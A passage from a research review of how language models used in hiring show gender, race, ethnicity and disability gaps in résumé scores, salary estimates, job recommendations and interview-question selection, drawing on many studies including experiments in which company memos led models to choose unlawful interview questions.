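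Deleting languages from a résumé may not hide the applicant's ethnicity. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested whether the other details could reveal ethnicity on their own. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Every résumé listed English as the only language, while community work, activities and interests suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases on average. They always succeeded with the most explicit cues, but their success rate with the faintest ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

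This knowledge hardly affected the models' scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale between minority applicants and their Anglo counterparts. The shortlisting test was less informative, because most models shortlisted everyone.

The Australian result is compatible with the top-score gaps in Singapore, since a single point can decide who comes first without changing the average much. The comparisons are harder to reconcile, because seven of Chen and Xiao's nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when allowed to. The studies used different models, countries and cues, so the cause of this difference is unclear. Together they show that a model can recognise a person's background without acting on it, so an accurate guess about ethnicity is not itself evidence of discrimination.

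### A college affiliation

A college is harder to remove from a résumé than a hobby because it is a normal part of an applicant's qualifications. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a line to just over 100 anonymised résumés from information technology workers, describing the applicant as an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The researchers paired colleges that were in the same city and had broadly similar academic standing.

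Four open-weight models decided whether to interview each applicant for a job at Meta. The prompts included a description of the company's culture and one of four instructions against bias. All four models favoured applicants with the historically Black affiliation. Averaged over the instructions, the gap was about 7.6 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B, and about 2.5 points for Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. When names signalled race in the same setting, the first two models favoured Black applicants by 10.3 and 11.6 points. For these two models, one line about an alumni network had roughly two thirds to three quarters of the effect of a name.

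Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region or academic focus, so they cannot be certain that the models were responding to race. Morehouse is also a men's college, while the other three admit both sexes. This difference probably did not cause the gap, because the same models generally favoured women when names revealed gender.

The researchers' best evidence for a racial explanation comes from suppressing patterns inside the models that they had linked to race and gender. They had identified these patterns using a separate set of prompts, which contained no college affiliations. Suppressing them shrank the average gap to about two points or less in every model. This makes race the most likely explanation, though the patterns could also represent things correlated with race.

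### Disability-related awards and disclosure forms

Disability often appears on a CV through an achievement. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) added four items to a computer science student's CV: being a finalist for a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. Each item referred to disability in general or to a particular disability. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to rank the longer CV against the original for a research job.

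The longer CV contained everything in the original and more, but GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. In the ten trials for each category, GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first five times when the added items referred to blindness, five times for disability in general, twice for depression, twice for cerebral palsy, once for deafness and never for autism. In its explanations, GPT-4 sometimes treated the awards as signs of a narrow research focus, although both CVs listed the same research experience.

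The study is small, with one CV, one job and ten trials for each version, and GPT-4 is long out of date. GPT-4 also chose one of two identical CVs over the other in three of ten trials. The researchers report that additional awards unrelated to disability did not count against the applicant, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 marked CVs down just for being longer.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond GPT-4. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave models applicants with the same race, gender, qualifications and experience who differed only in their answer to a question about disability. The models consistently favoured applicants who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. Declining to answer can therefore act as a cue when other applicants answer the question. Disability remains less studied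 than race and gender, according to the review *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

### What deleting names can and cannot achieve

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested the simplest remedy on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. They gave each résumé 12 male and 12 female first names in turn, all with the surname Sato, and asked five models to score the applicants from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each showed a significant gap in favour of women, while Llama 3.3 70B did not.

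The researchers then used a privacy filter to replace every name with a placeholder. In this comparison, the advantage for female applicants fell from 0.139 points with the name to about 0.004 without it.

The male and female versions differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical, and any remaining difference in the model's output was noise. The result confirms that the names caused the gap, but it does not show that deleting names from real applications would be as effective. Real men and women also differ in their activities, career histories and wording, and a Japanese résumé in this format normally includes a photograph.

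GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder replaced the deleted text, so the researchers excluded the model from the results for redacted résumés. An employer that redacts résumés this way would need to check that the model still evaluates applicants.

Deleting names reliably prevents a model from reacting to them, but it cannot guarantee equal outcomes between groups. In the Texas applications that Gaebler and colleagues redacted, the groups' relative selection rates hardly changed. An employer can also use a rule to delete separate fields, such as languages, but not hints scattered through descriptions of a person's work and interests. Removing whole sections would take out more of these hints, but it would also remove useful evidence. For example, the student in the GPT-4 experiment could hide a disability only by leaving out a scholarship and a leadership award.

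If a model helps to write a résumé, the person's name can also leave traces in the text. Leininger and colleagues had models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple statistical classifier still correctly identified the gender of the original name in 82.5% of the résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% by guessing. It could barely distinguish résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names, if at all.

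The main clue to gender was a word for "specialist". The models used the gender-neutral *Fachkraft* more often for women, while GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann* for men. Merging *Fachmann* with its feminine form *Fachfrau* did not remove the difference, because *Fachkraft* remained a separate word. The researchers did not test whether this clue would affect a screening model's decisions. Applicants can avoid creating it by leaving their name out of the prompt and adding it to the finished résumé.

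## How the form of the answer changes the gap

Changing only the form of the answer can widen the gap, remove it or reverse its direction. An employer can ask a model whether to interview an applicant, how she scores out of ten, what to pay her, where she ranks among the others, or which of two jobs suits her better. The first three are usually *separate judgements*, because the model is given one applicant at a time. Rankings and job assignments are *relative judgements*, in which one person's gain is another's loss.

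### Separate judgements and comparisons

Psychologists have found that people who endorse equality can still favour one group when choosing between two candidates, and that such choices reveal more than separate ratings do. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. GPT-4 treated groups almost equally when they gave it 70 yes-or-no decision questions of the kind Tamkin and colleagues introduced. They then had it write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate and asked which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job and the Black candidate for the secretarial one.

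The full experiment covered eight models from 2024 or earlier and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. An answer scored 1 if it disadvantaged the marginalised group and 0 if it did the reverse, so an unbiased model would average 0.5. The averages differed significantly from 0.5 for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. For most of those 19, the answers disadvantaged the marginalised group, although the models favoured gay candidates. The models declined about a fifth of the tasks.

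The researchers also gave GPT-4 a word-association test, in which it had to attach "black" or "white" to each word in a list. It chose "white" for all eight pleasant words and "black" for all eight unpleasant ones. The job assignments and other decisions showed a weaker bias than the word associations did.

These results do not prove that comparison itself caused the bias. The yes-or-no questions and the assignments concerned different situations, and GPT-4 wrote the two candidates' profiles, which may have differed in more than race.

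*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, because the texts and questions stayed the same and only whether the model saw one text or two changed. The test used 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English, each paired with a Standard American English version that crowdworkers wrote to express the same intent. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, laziness and politeness.

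When the models rated each tweet alone, they rated the standard English versions higher on positive traits and the African American English versions higher on negative ones. The differences grew when the two versions appeared side by side, and naming the dialects made the bias worse. In other Llama models, however, side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase the bias unless the prompt named the dialects.

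Asking a model to choose between two people can reveal a preference that does not show when it judges each one separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a man's name lowers the log odds of a favourable answer by 0.1. For a strong applicant, the probability of a "yes" is 95% with a woman's name and 94.5% with a man's, so a model with random variation switched off answers "yes" to both. If the same 0.1 separates the two in a forced choice, the probability of choosing the woman is 52.5%, and with random variation still off the model picks her every time.

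Allowing ties can remove this effect, since a model may then return a tie almost every time, as most of the models Chen and Xiao tested did. Employers with one vacancy can't accept a tie, so a test that allows ties may understate the effect when the model has to choose.

### The order of the candidates

A forced choice also lets the candidates' order in the prompt affect the result. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that differences between the CVs would cancel out. Every model chose the woman more often. Across more than 30,000 decisions, the models chose her 56.9% of the time, according to Gainrep's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study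 finds*. The candidates' order also affected the choices, both in this experiment and in Rozado's later report, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*.

The order in which candidates are listed can hide a model's preference or make it appear reversed. Suppose the woman's name adds 0.1 to the log odds of being chosen and being listed first adds 0.3. The model chooses the woman 59.9% of the time when she is listed first and 45.0% of the time when she is listed second. A researcher who always listed her second would conclude that the model preferred men. Averaging the two orders gives 52.4%, close to the 52.5% expected without an order effect. But if random variation in the model's answers is switched off, the first candidate wins every time, and the average is exactly 50%. Averaging then avoids the false conclusion that the model prefers men, but it also hides the model's preference for women.

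Separate scores for men and women tend to be closer together. *FAIRE* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average résumé scores for male and female names in the same occupation were typically within about a tenth of a point of each other. The models and résumés differ from Rozado's, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Ranking by text similarity

Some early research on résumé screening used a different mechanism, in which the model never answers a question about the applicant. An *embedding model* converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. Software can then rank résumés by how closely their vectors match that of a job description. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, r for the résumé and j for the job:

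similarity = (r · j) / (|r| |j|)

The name at the top of a résumé slightly changes r and therefore the résumé's rank, even though the name is irrelevant to the job.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested this kind of ranking with more than 500 résumés in nine occupations. The three embedding models they tested favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases, as Keita and colleagues note, and Brookings' *Gender, race and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that Black men fared especially badly. These results are better read as a finding about the text-matching systems of 2024 than as evidence that chatbots prefer White men, which is how people sometimes cite them. A model that writes a "yes" or a score reaches its answer differently.

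### Salaries, job titles and recommendations for the same résumé

Keita and colleagues asked language models for three forms of answer about the same people. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés from 24 occupational categories and made twelve versions of each. Every résumé had a male and a female version for a White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American applicant. One résumé described Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", in one version and Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead", in another. The work history, education and skills were identical.

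Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read all 29,808 versions, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert trained in fairness. They estimated a salary, listed ten suitable job titles and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences. Each answer came from a separate request.

Across the five models and two roles, the salary gap in favour of male versions ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the average salary for the female versions. The gap favoured men within all six racial and ethnic groups. Differences between those groups were less consistent. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama.

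The researchers also told the models to base the salary "on the name only", but still supplied the whole résumé. This widened the gender gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. Mistral's gap in the recruiter role, for example, rose from 2.1% to 4.3%. Because the models were told to use the name, these results show how wide the gap can get but don't measure it in ordinary use.

To separate the effect of the name from that of the gendered descriptions, the researchers took 300 of the résumés, in White and Black versions, and paired a man's name, title and pronouns with the "female" wording and a woman's with the "male" wording. This experiment covered four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. The table gives the results for the recruiter role, as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions. Positive figures indicate an advantage for men or male-coded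 wording.

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect only in Llama, where they added 1.99%. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in every model and both roles. Some of that wording, such as "business leader", could also suggest relevant experience, so its effect may not be due to gender.

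The lists of job titles showed a much smaller difference. The first title was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for male versions, and the male wording included phrases such as "senior manager". The male and female lists shared few exact titles, but this is weak evidence of bias because, in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, lists for a man and a woman overlapped about as much as two lists from the same prompt.

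In the written recommendations, the models used a larger share of warm adjectives for women and of assertive ones for men. Much of this difference arose because the models repeated words the researchers had put in the résumés. When the researchers removed those words from the analysis, the difference in warmth disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral in the recruiter role, but 70% of it remained for DeepSeek. An auditor would have reported a slight difference between men and women from job titles alone, but a consistent advantage for men from salaries alone.

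### Résumés that a model writes and then scores

Keita and colleagues chose the gendered wording themselves, but in real applications a model may supply it. Elass (2024) registered a plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, for a team at Bocconi University to study how models write CVs and then screen them. The team published its results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026.

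The researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, an average of 60 per occupation from each model. Antipov (2026) lists the models in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Women's résumés more often emphasised friendliness, helpfulness and a willingness to take on extra duties, traits that seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81% of the time.

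The models then scored the résumés. In occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. In those where women hold more than 80%, women's scores were higher by roughly the same amount. Averaged over all occupations, the gap almost vanished.

Part of the difference came from the wording and part from the stated gender. Models could score the same document differently when the researchers changed only the applicant's gender from female to male. A woman applying for a male-dominated job could therefore be disadvantaged first by the description a model wrote for her and then by the score.

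A small gap in scores can produce a larger gap in selection when many applicants score close to the cut-off, because losing a point or two moves a noticeable share of them from acceptance to rejection. In the team's hiring simulation, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening.

The score gap changed direction between occupations and nearly cancelled out, but the gap in recommended salaries still favoured men overall. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women.

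More detail about education and experience reduced the differences in how models wrote the résumés, but not the bias in scoring. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School notes in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that asking for gender neutrality changed little, but an instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%.

Carrasco Farré, who did not take part in the study, argues that opposite gaps in different occupations explain why earlier research seemed contradictory. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern with one model and more than 14,000 artificial Mexican CVs. Women's CVs scored higher for jobs such as truck driving when the name and gender were changed to a man's, while men's CVs scored higher for nursing and primary teaching when they were changed to a woman's. But occupation cannot be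 the whole explanation, because the models in Rozado's study chose women more often overall, while Keita and colleagues found higher salaries for men in a sample that covered many occupations. These studies also differed in the form of answer, the models and the cues.

### Why a model can favour women for interviews and men in pay

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found both gaps with the same résumés. They gave 120 real résumés, with the names or pronouns varied, to seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. In separate requests, they asked the models to rate how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, to decide whether to hire the candidate for one of a limited number of places, and to suggest total pay for a candidate the employer was excited to hire.

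Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and the models rated women as more qualified in almost every test. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The largest difference was in Mistral's offers for consulting jobs under one version of the prompt, where women were offered 89 cents for each dollar offered to men. Averaged over industries, Mistral's gap was under 3 cents on the dollar.

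When the researchers asked for a reason along with the hiring decision, the models hired 15% fewer candidates in the test with gendered names and 26% fewer in the test with pronouns, but the gender gaps did not consistently shrink.

Newer models show a similar split, though mostly across separate experiments. In yes-or-no tests by Gao and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 invited women to interview 2.12 percentage points more often than men. Keita and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model as a recruiter and found that it estimated salaries 2.3% higher for men. They point out that such findings need not conflict, because an interview decision and a salary estimate are different outputs.

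A human manager might try to keep hiring and salary decisions consistent, but a model that receives them as separate requests has no record of its other answer. The two answers also don't have to follow from a single estimate of the applicant's worth. A "yes" expresses approval of a person, and Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when such a question seems to risk a biased answer. A salary estimate is closer to a prediction of what employers pay, and women in the United States who worked full time earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned in March 2024. A model that reproduced even part of that difference would offer women less while still favoring them in hiring.

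The Bocconi results fit this explanation, since the salary gap was largest in occupations where real pay is most unequal. When a name, rather than a direct statement, conveyed gender, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women in those occupations, but GPT-5.4 recommended higher ones. No one has yet tested directly whether market prediction causes the gap.

Women's advantage in hiring does not compensate for their lower salary offers, because the two gaps affect different people. Men who lose an interview gain nothing from the higher salary they would have been offered, and women who receive an offer are paid less than a man with the same résumé would have been. An employer who checked only interview rates would find the men who lost interviews but miss the women who were offered less.

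## How workplace detail and employers' instructions change the gap

An employer's request to a model often contains more than a résumé and a question. It may include a description of the company, the job advertisement, a tight limit on how many people the manager can interview, or instructions from someone more senior. None of this is about the applicant, but it can create, widen or remove a gap.

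The tone of a request can also change the size of the gap. Tamkin and colleagues tried six other styles of their questions on Claude 2.0. Emotional lines about the importance of the decision widened the gaps, and a formal list narrowed them. The other four versions used the first person, set out pros and cons, contained typing errors, or hinted at a preference with phrases such as "looking for a clean-cut all-American type". The direction of the gaps stayed the same, but the average score varied about as much between styles as between the instructions against discrimination that the researchers tested. Two employers who described the same applicants in different tones could therefore have measured quite different gaps in the same model.

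### Company descriptions and hiring limits

Karvonen and Marks compared simple prompts, which followed earlier studies, with realistic prompts that also included a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some realistic prompts also included an instruction to interview only applicants in roughly the top 10%. Names and pronouns signalled the applicants' race and gender. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, as in their college experiment, and the main results are averages over the four.

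With the simple prompts, four open-weight models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. When the prompts included a description of Meta, all four favoured Black applicants, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller. Across all settings, average gaps reached 12 points, and the gaps for some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15.

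The effects of the added details were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the description of Meta no longer produced a measurable racial gap. Adding the top-10% limit brought the gap back, though the written reasons never mentioned race.

Part of the increase may be a ceiling effect. Mistral Small accepted about 87% of applicants in the simple setting, which left little room for a gap, but only about 40% in the realistic one. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the ceiling explains only part of the increase. A 2-point gap around 87% is a difference of about 0.18 in log odds, which around 40% would produce a gap of about 4 points, not the observed 11. The added context therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to race as well as stricter.

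A model that judges each applicant separately can't apply a limit on interviews as a real quota, because it has no record of how many others it has accepted. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the original limit, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that part of the main experiment. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with a looser limit of 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants. It accepted 39%, about four times the share the prompt allowed, and chose Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones.

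Meta's careers page included passages about people from all backgrounds and the need for many different voices. Karvonen and Marks thought this language, together with the instructions against discrimination, might explain why the gaps favoured Black and female applicants. They deleted that part of the page, though a few general phrases such as "Serve everyone" remained, and retested the commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size, so the effect can appear without a company advertising its commitment to diversity. Descriptions of General Motors and the software company Palantir also produced gaps favouring Black and female applicants.

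The instructions against bias are harder to rule out as a cause. They appeared in every prompt, so the experiment can't show what effect a company description would have without those instructions. The prompts also lacked a detailed job description, which a real employer would normally supply.

Other experiments agree only in part. Hoffstedde and colleagues expected that Japan's historically male-dominated corporate culture might weaken the preference for women, but the preference persisted there. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups in its hiring task, although the internal signals that influenced those rates differed between groups. Realistic detail can produce a large gap, but not in every model and task.

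### The wording of a job advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the job advertisement instead of the company description. They wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair sharing a job title. One advertisement in each pair welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can signal that the employer wants people like those it already has. Six small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, acted as recruiters and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's race but gave no résumé.

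| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

The exclusionary wording lowered Black candidates' scores the most, but White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. Black candidates' average lead over White candidates shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09.

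That average combines models that behaved differently. Under the exclusionary wording, Mistral 7B scored non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White ones, a penalty that does not appear in the combined results. Under the inclusive wording, Gemma 3 4B scored non-White candidates as much as 2.03 points higher.

The models in this experiment were recommending a job to a person, as a job site does, so a low score could mean either that the candidate seemed unsuitable or that the workplace seemed unwelcoming. A second experiment fits the latter explanation. The models were told to answer as job seekers of a stated race and rate their interest in the same advertisements. Black personas now had the lowest average under the exclusionary wording, at 6.88, compared with 7.42 for White ones. The exclusionary wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when the prompt gave no race, by 0.68 for White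 personas and by 1.60 for Black ones. Whatever the reason for a low score, a job site that used these scores would show people different vacancies because of their race.

The researchers also compared advertisements containing words such as "competitive" and "decisive" with ones containing words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". In the recruiter role, women averaged 7.53 for the cooperative advertisements and 6.72 for the competitive ones. Men's scores fell much less, from 7.11 to 6.85, and that drop was not statistically significant. Women therefore scored 0.42 points above men for the cooperative advertisements and 0.13 below them for the competitive ones. The drop for women remained when the models saw only the job description but disappeared when they saw only the job title. The two sets advertised different jobs, so the duties may have contributed as well as the adjectives.

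These prompts probably exaggerate the effects because they gave the models almost no information except race or gender. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) asked six open-weight models to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for each of 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job portal. Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned writing, counselling or flexible hours, and the man when it mentioned coding, frequent travel or night shifts. Individual words in the advertisements together explained nearly half of the variation in its probability of choosing the woman. These are correlations, since real advertisements differ in many ways at once.

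### Stated preferences and assigned personalities

About 2% of the Indian advertisements stated a preference for men or women, which many countries prohibit. The models largely followed these preferences. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measured the agreement between the models' choices and the stated preferences with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% when two sets of choices agree only as often as chance would predict and 100% when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 55% for IBM's Granite to 92% for Mistral's Ministral. Ministral chose the woman for only 1.4% of advertisements overall, so its 92% means that it usually abandoned its strong preference for men when an employer asked for a woman.

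Assigning the model a personality could also change which candidate it chose. Without one, Llama 3.1 chose the woman in 41.0% of the cases in which it made a choice. The share fell to 11% when the prompt described a disagreeable recruiter and rose above 95% when it described one very open to new experience. The model also refused to choose far more often as the disagreeable recruiter, on the grounds that choosing by gender would be discriminatory. In another test, the model imitated 99 historical figures, and as the women's rights advocate Mary Wollstonecraft it chose the woman more than 95% of the time.

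These shifts are much larger than the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, but the tasks are not comparable. "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" were identical apart from their titles, so almost any influence could determine the choice. With real résumés, the choice would depend on differences between applicants as well as the assigned personality.

### Memos that ask for unlawful questions

An employer's instructions can also lead a model to produce something unlawful before anyone has applied. To test this, *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) compiled 200 interview questions, 150 of them lawful and 50 that US federal employment law forbids or restricts. Of the unlawful questions, 15 concern disability and 11 religion. The other 24 ask about sex or marital status, national origin, genetic information, pregnancy, race or colour. Nine US lawyers checked the labels. Three reviewed each unlawful question,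 and at least two of the three agreed with the label for 48 of the 50. Most disagreements were about whether a question breaks the law by itself or is only evidence of intent to discriminate.

The prompt gave the model the role of a hiring manager at a company with 50 employees, large enough for these laws to apply. The model had to choose 25 interview questions from a list. The *illegal selection rate* is the share of its chosen questions that are unlawful, so two out of 25 gives a rate of 8%. Choosing at random would average 25%, because a quarter of the list is unlawful.

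The researchers tested each model at seven levels of context:

| Level | What the request contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | The job title |
| 2 | The title and six typical duties |
| 3 | The title, duties and any special working conditions, such as heavy lifting or night shifts |
| 4 | Level 3 and a hiring manager's request to explore applicants' private lives |
| 5 | Level 3 and a senior executive's request for a fuller assessment, which usually acknowledges that hiring rules exist |
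| 6 | Level 3 and a company policy that lists personal topics for assessment |
| 7 | Level 3 and a memo that presents health screening as an insurance requirement |

The last four levels are alternatives, so each request contained at most one memo. The researchers wrote five versions of each memo and used 20 jobs, from construction painter to statistician. In March and April 2026, they tested 18 models at every level, with and without legal reminders, in 50,400 trials. A second run with more random variation in the answers brought the total to about 100,000.

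Job details made little difference to the illegal selection rate. At the first three levels, no model's rate exceeded 6.6%, and rates did not rise consistently as the request became more detailed. Some details did affect which topics the models chose, with physically demanding jobs, for example, leading to more questions about disability.

All four memos raised the rate. The company policy and the insurance memo raised it most, followed by the hiring manager's request and then the senior executive's. Averaged over the models, the rate was 13.2 percentage points higher with the insurance memo than with job details alone. In the worst models, the policy and insurance memos pushed it above 40%, well above the rate for random choice, which means these models were actively choosing unlawful questions rather than just failing to screen them out.

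Rates varied widely between models. With the insurance memo, the rate fell across OpenAI's releases, from 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. But newer or larger models did not always have lower rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.9% over all seven levels without a legal reminder, compared with 5.8% for the newer Gemini 3 Flash and 21.1% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average, at 0.05%.

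A good result without a memo did little to predict how a model would respond to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose no unlawful questions when given only job details, but chose them 63.4% of the time with the company policy. Across the 18 models, the rate at level 3 was only weakly related to the largest increase that a memo caused, and not to a statistically significant degree. An employer who tested a model only with ordinary job descriptions could easily have chosen one of those most vulnerable to memos.

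The researchers also let three models reason before choosing. The table shows the models' average illegal selection rates. "Brief reasoning" is the lower of the two reasoning settings.

| Model | Job details | Manager's request | Company policy | Company policy, brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 51.1% | 63.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 14.5% | 17.3% |

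Reasoning increased the rate of unlawful choices in Gemini and Qwen when the request included the company policy. The smaller increase in Sonnet was not statistically significant, and the researchers also had to change the setting that controls random variation in its answers. Sonnet's average rate over the seven levels was 2.47%, but almost all of its unlawful choices came in answers with more or fewer than the 25 questions the prompt required. In answers with exactly 25, the rate was 0.10%.

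When the models chose unlawful questions, they most often chose ones that sounded relevant to the work, which would also be the easiest for a busy manager to overlook. When a memo was present, they picked a question about childcare arrangements in 12.9% of trials and one about the number of children in 4.9%. They chose a question about religious holidays four times as often as one about religious affiliation.

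### Legal reminders

Nghiem and colleagues tested three reminders, each placed just before the list of questions. The shortest was one sentence telling the model to comply with US federal employment law. A longer one also named five statutes and told the model not to choose questions about characteristics such as race, religion and disability. The longest added about 1,600 tokens of legal text.

When the request included the company policy, the one-sentence reminder lowered the illegal selection rate by a median of 5.7 percentage points, and the longer one by 10.6. Adding the legal text increased the reduction only to 10.9. With the insurance memo, the three reductions were 5.6, 7.5 and 6.9 points. The reminders had little effect without a memo, when most rates were already close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most. Its average rate over the four memos fell from 36.9% to 1.2% with the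 longer reminder.

The researchers suggest that the models already know the relevant law and that the reminder prompts them to apply it. The small benefit of the legal text supports this. But the longer reminder also listed the topics to avoid, and a model could follow that list without knowing why the questions were unlawful.

A manager who wants to know about applicants' health is unlikely to add a reminder, so the company that supplies the hiring software may have to include one in every request. Even with a reminder, some models continued to choose unlawful questions.

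### Human recruiters under the same policy

Official policies sway people too. Nghiem and colleagues gave the task to human resources professionals with hiring experience. Those who saw only the job title and duties had an illegal selection rate of 1.20%. The rate was 11.63% in a separate group that also saw the company policy, and the longer legal reminder lowered it to 1.89%. With the same policy and no reminder, nine of the 18 models had a higher rate than the professionals, and six exceeded 20%.

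The human figures come from only 34 to 41 people per condition, because the researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing either of two attention checks. With everyone included, the rate was 5.10% without the policy and 12.03% with it. The policy still clearly raised the rate, but by less. The exclusions especially affect the comparison with the models at level 2, because the worst of them, GPT-4o-mini, had a rate of 5.3%.

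### What the interview test leaves out

Choosing from a list is easier to score than a real conversation but less natural, because a manager would rarely give a model a list in which every fourth question is unlawful. The prompt also forbade commentary, so a model could not choose 25 questions and add a warning about the memo without breaking its instructions.

In a small additional test, four models wrote their own questions instead of choosing from a list. With job details alone, at most about 1% of the questions were unlawful. With the company policy, the share rose to between 6% and 11% for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 73% of these requests, although it had usually complied when choosing from the list. The percentages are rough because other language models graded the questions and the test covered only five jobs. They still suggest that the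 policy's effect does not depend on a ready-made list.

HireWatch covers only federal law, and some state and local laws are stricter. The illegal selection rate also doesn't measure a gap between groups, because the test involved no applicants. An employer might ask everyone the same unlawful question and ignore the answers. But the answers reveal protected attributes that may not have been on the résumé, and a manager or model could then use them in the decision.

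### Why a business reason may work better than a personal request

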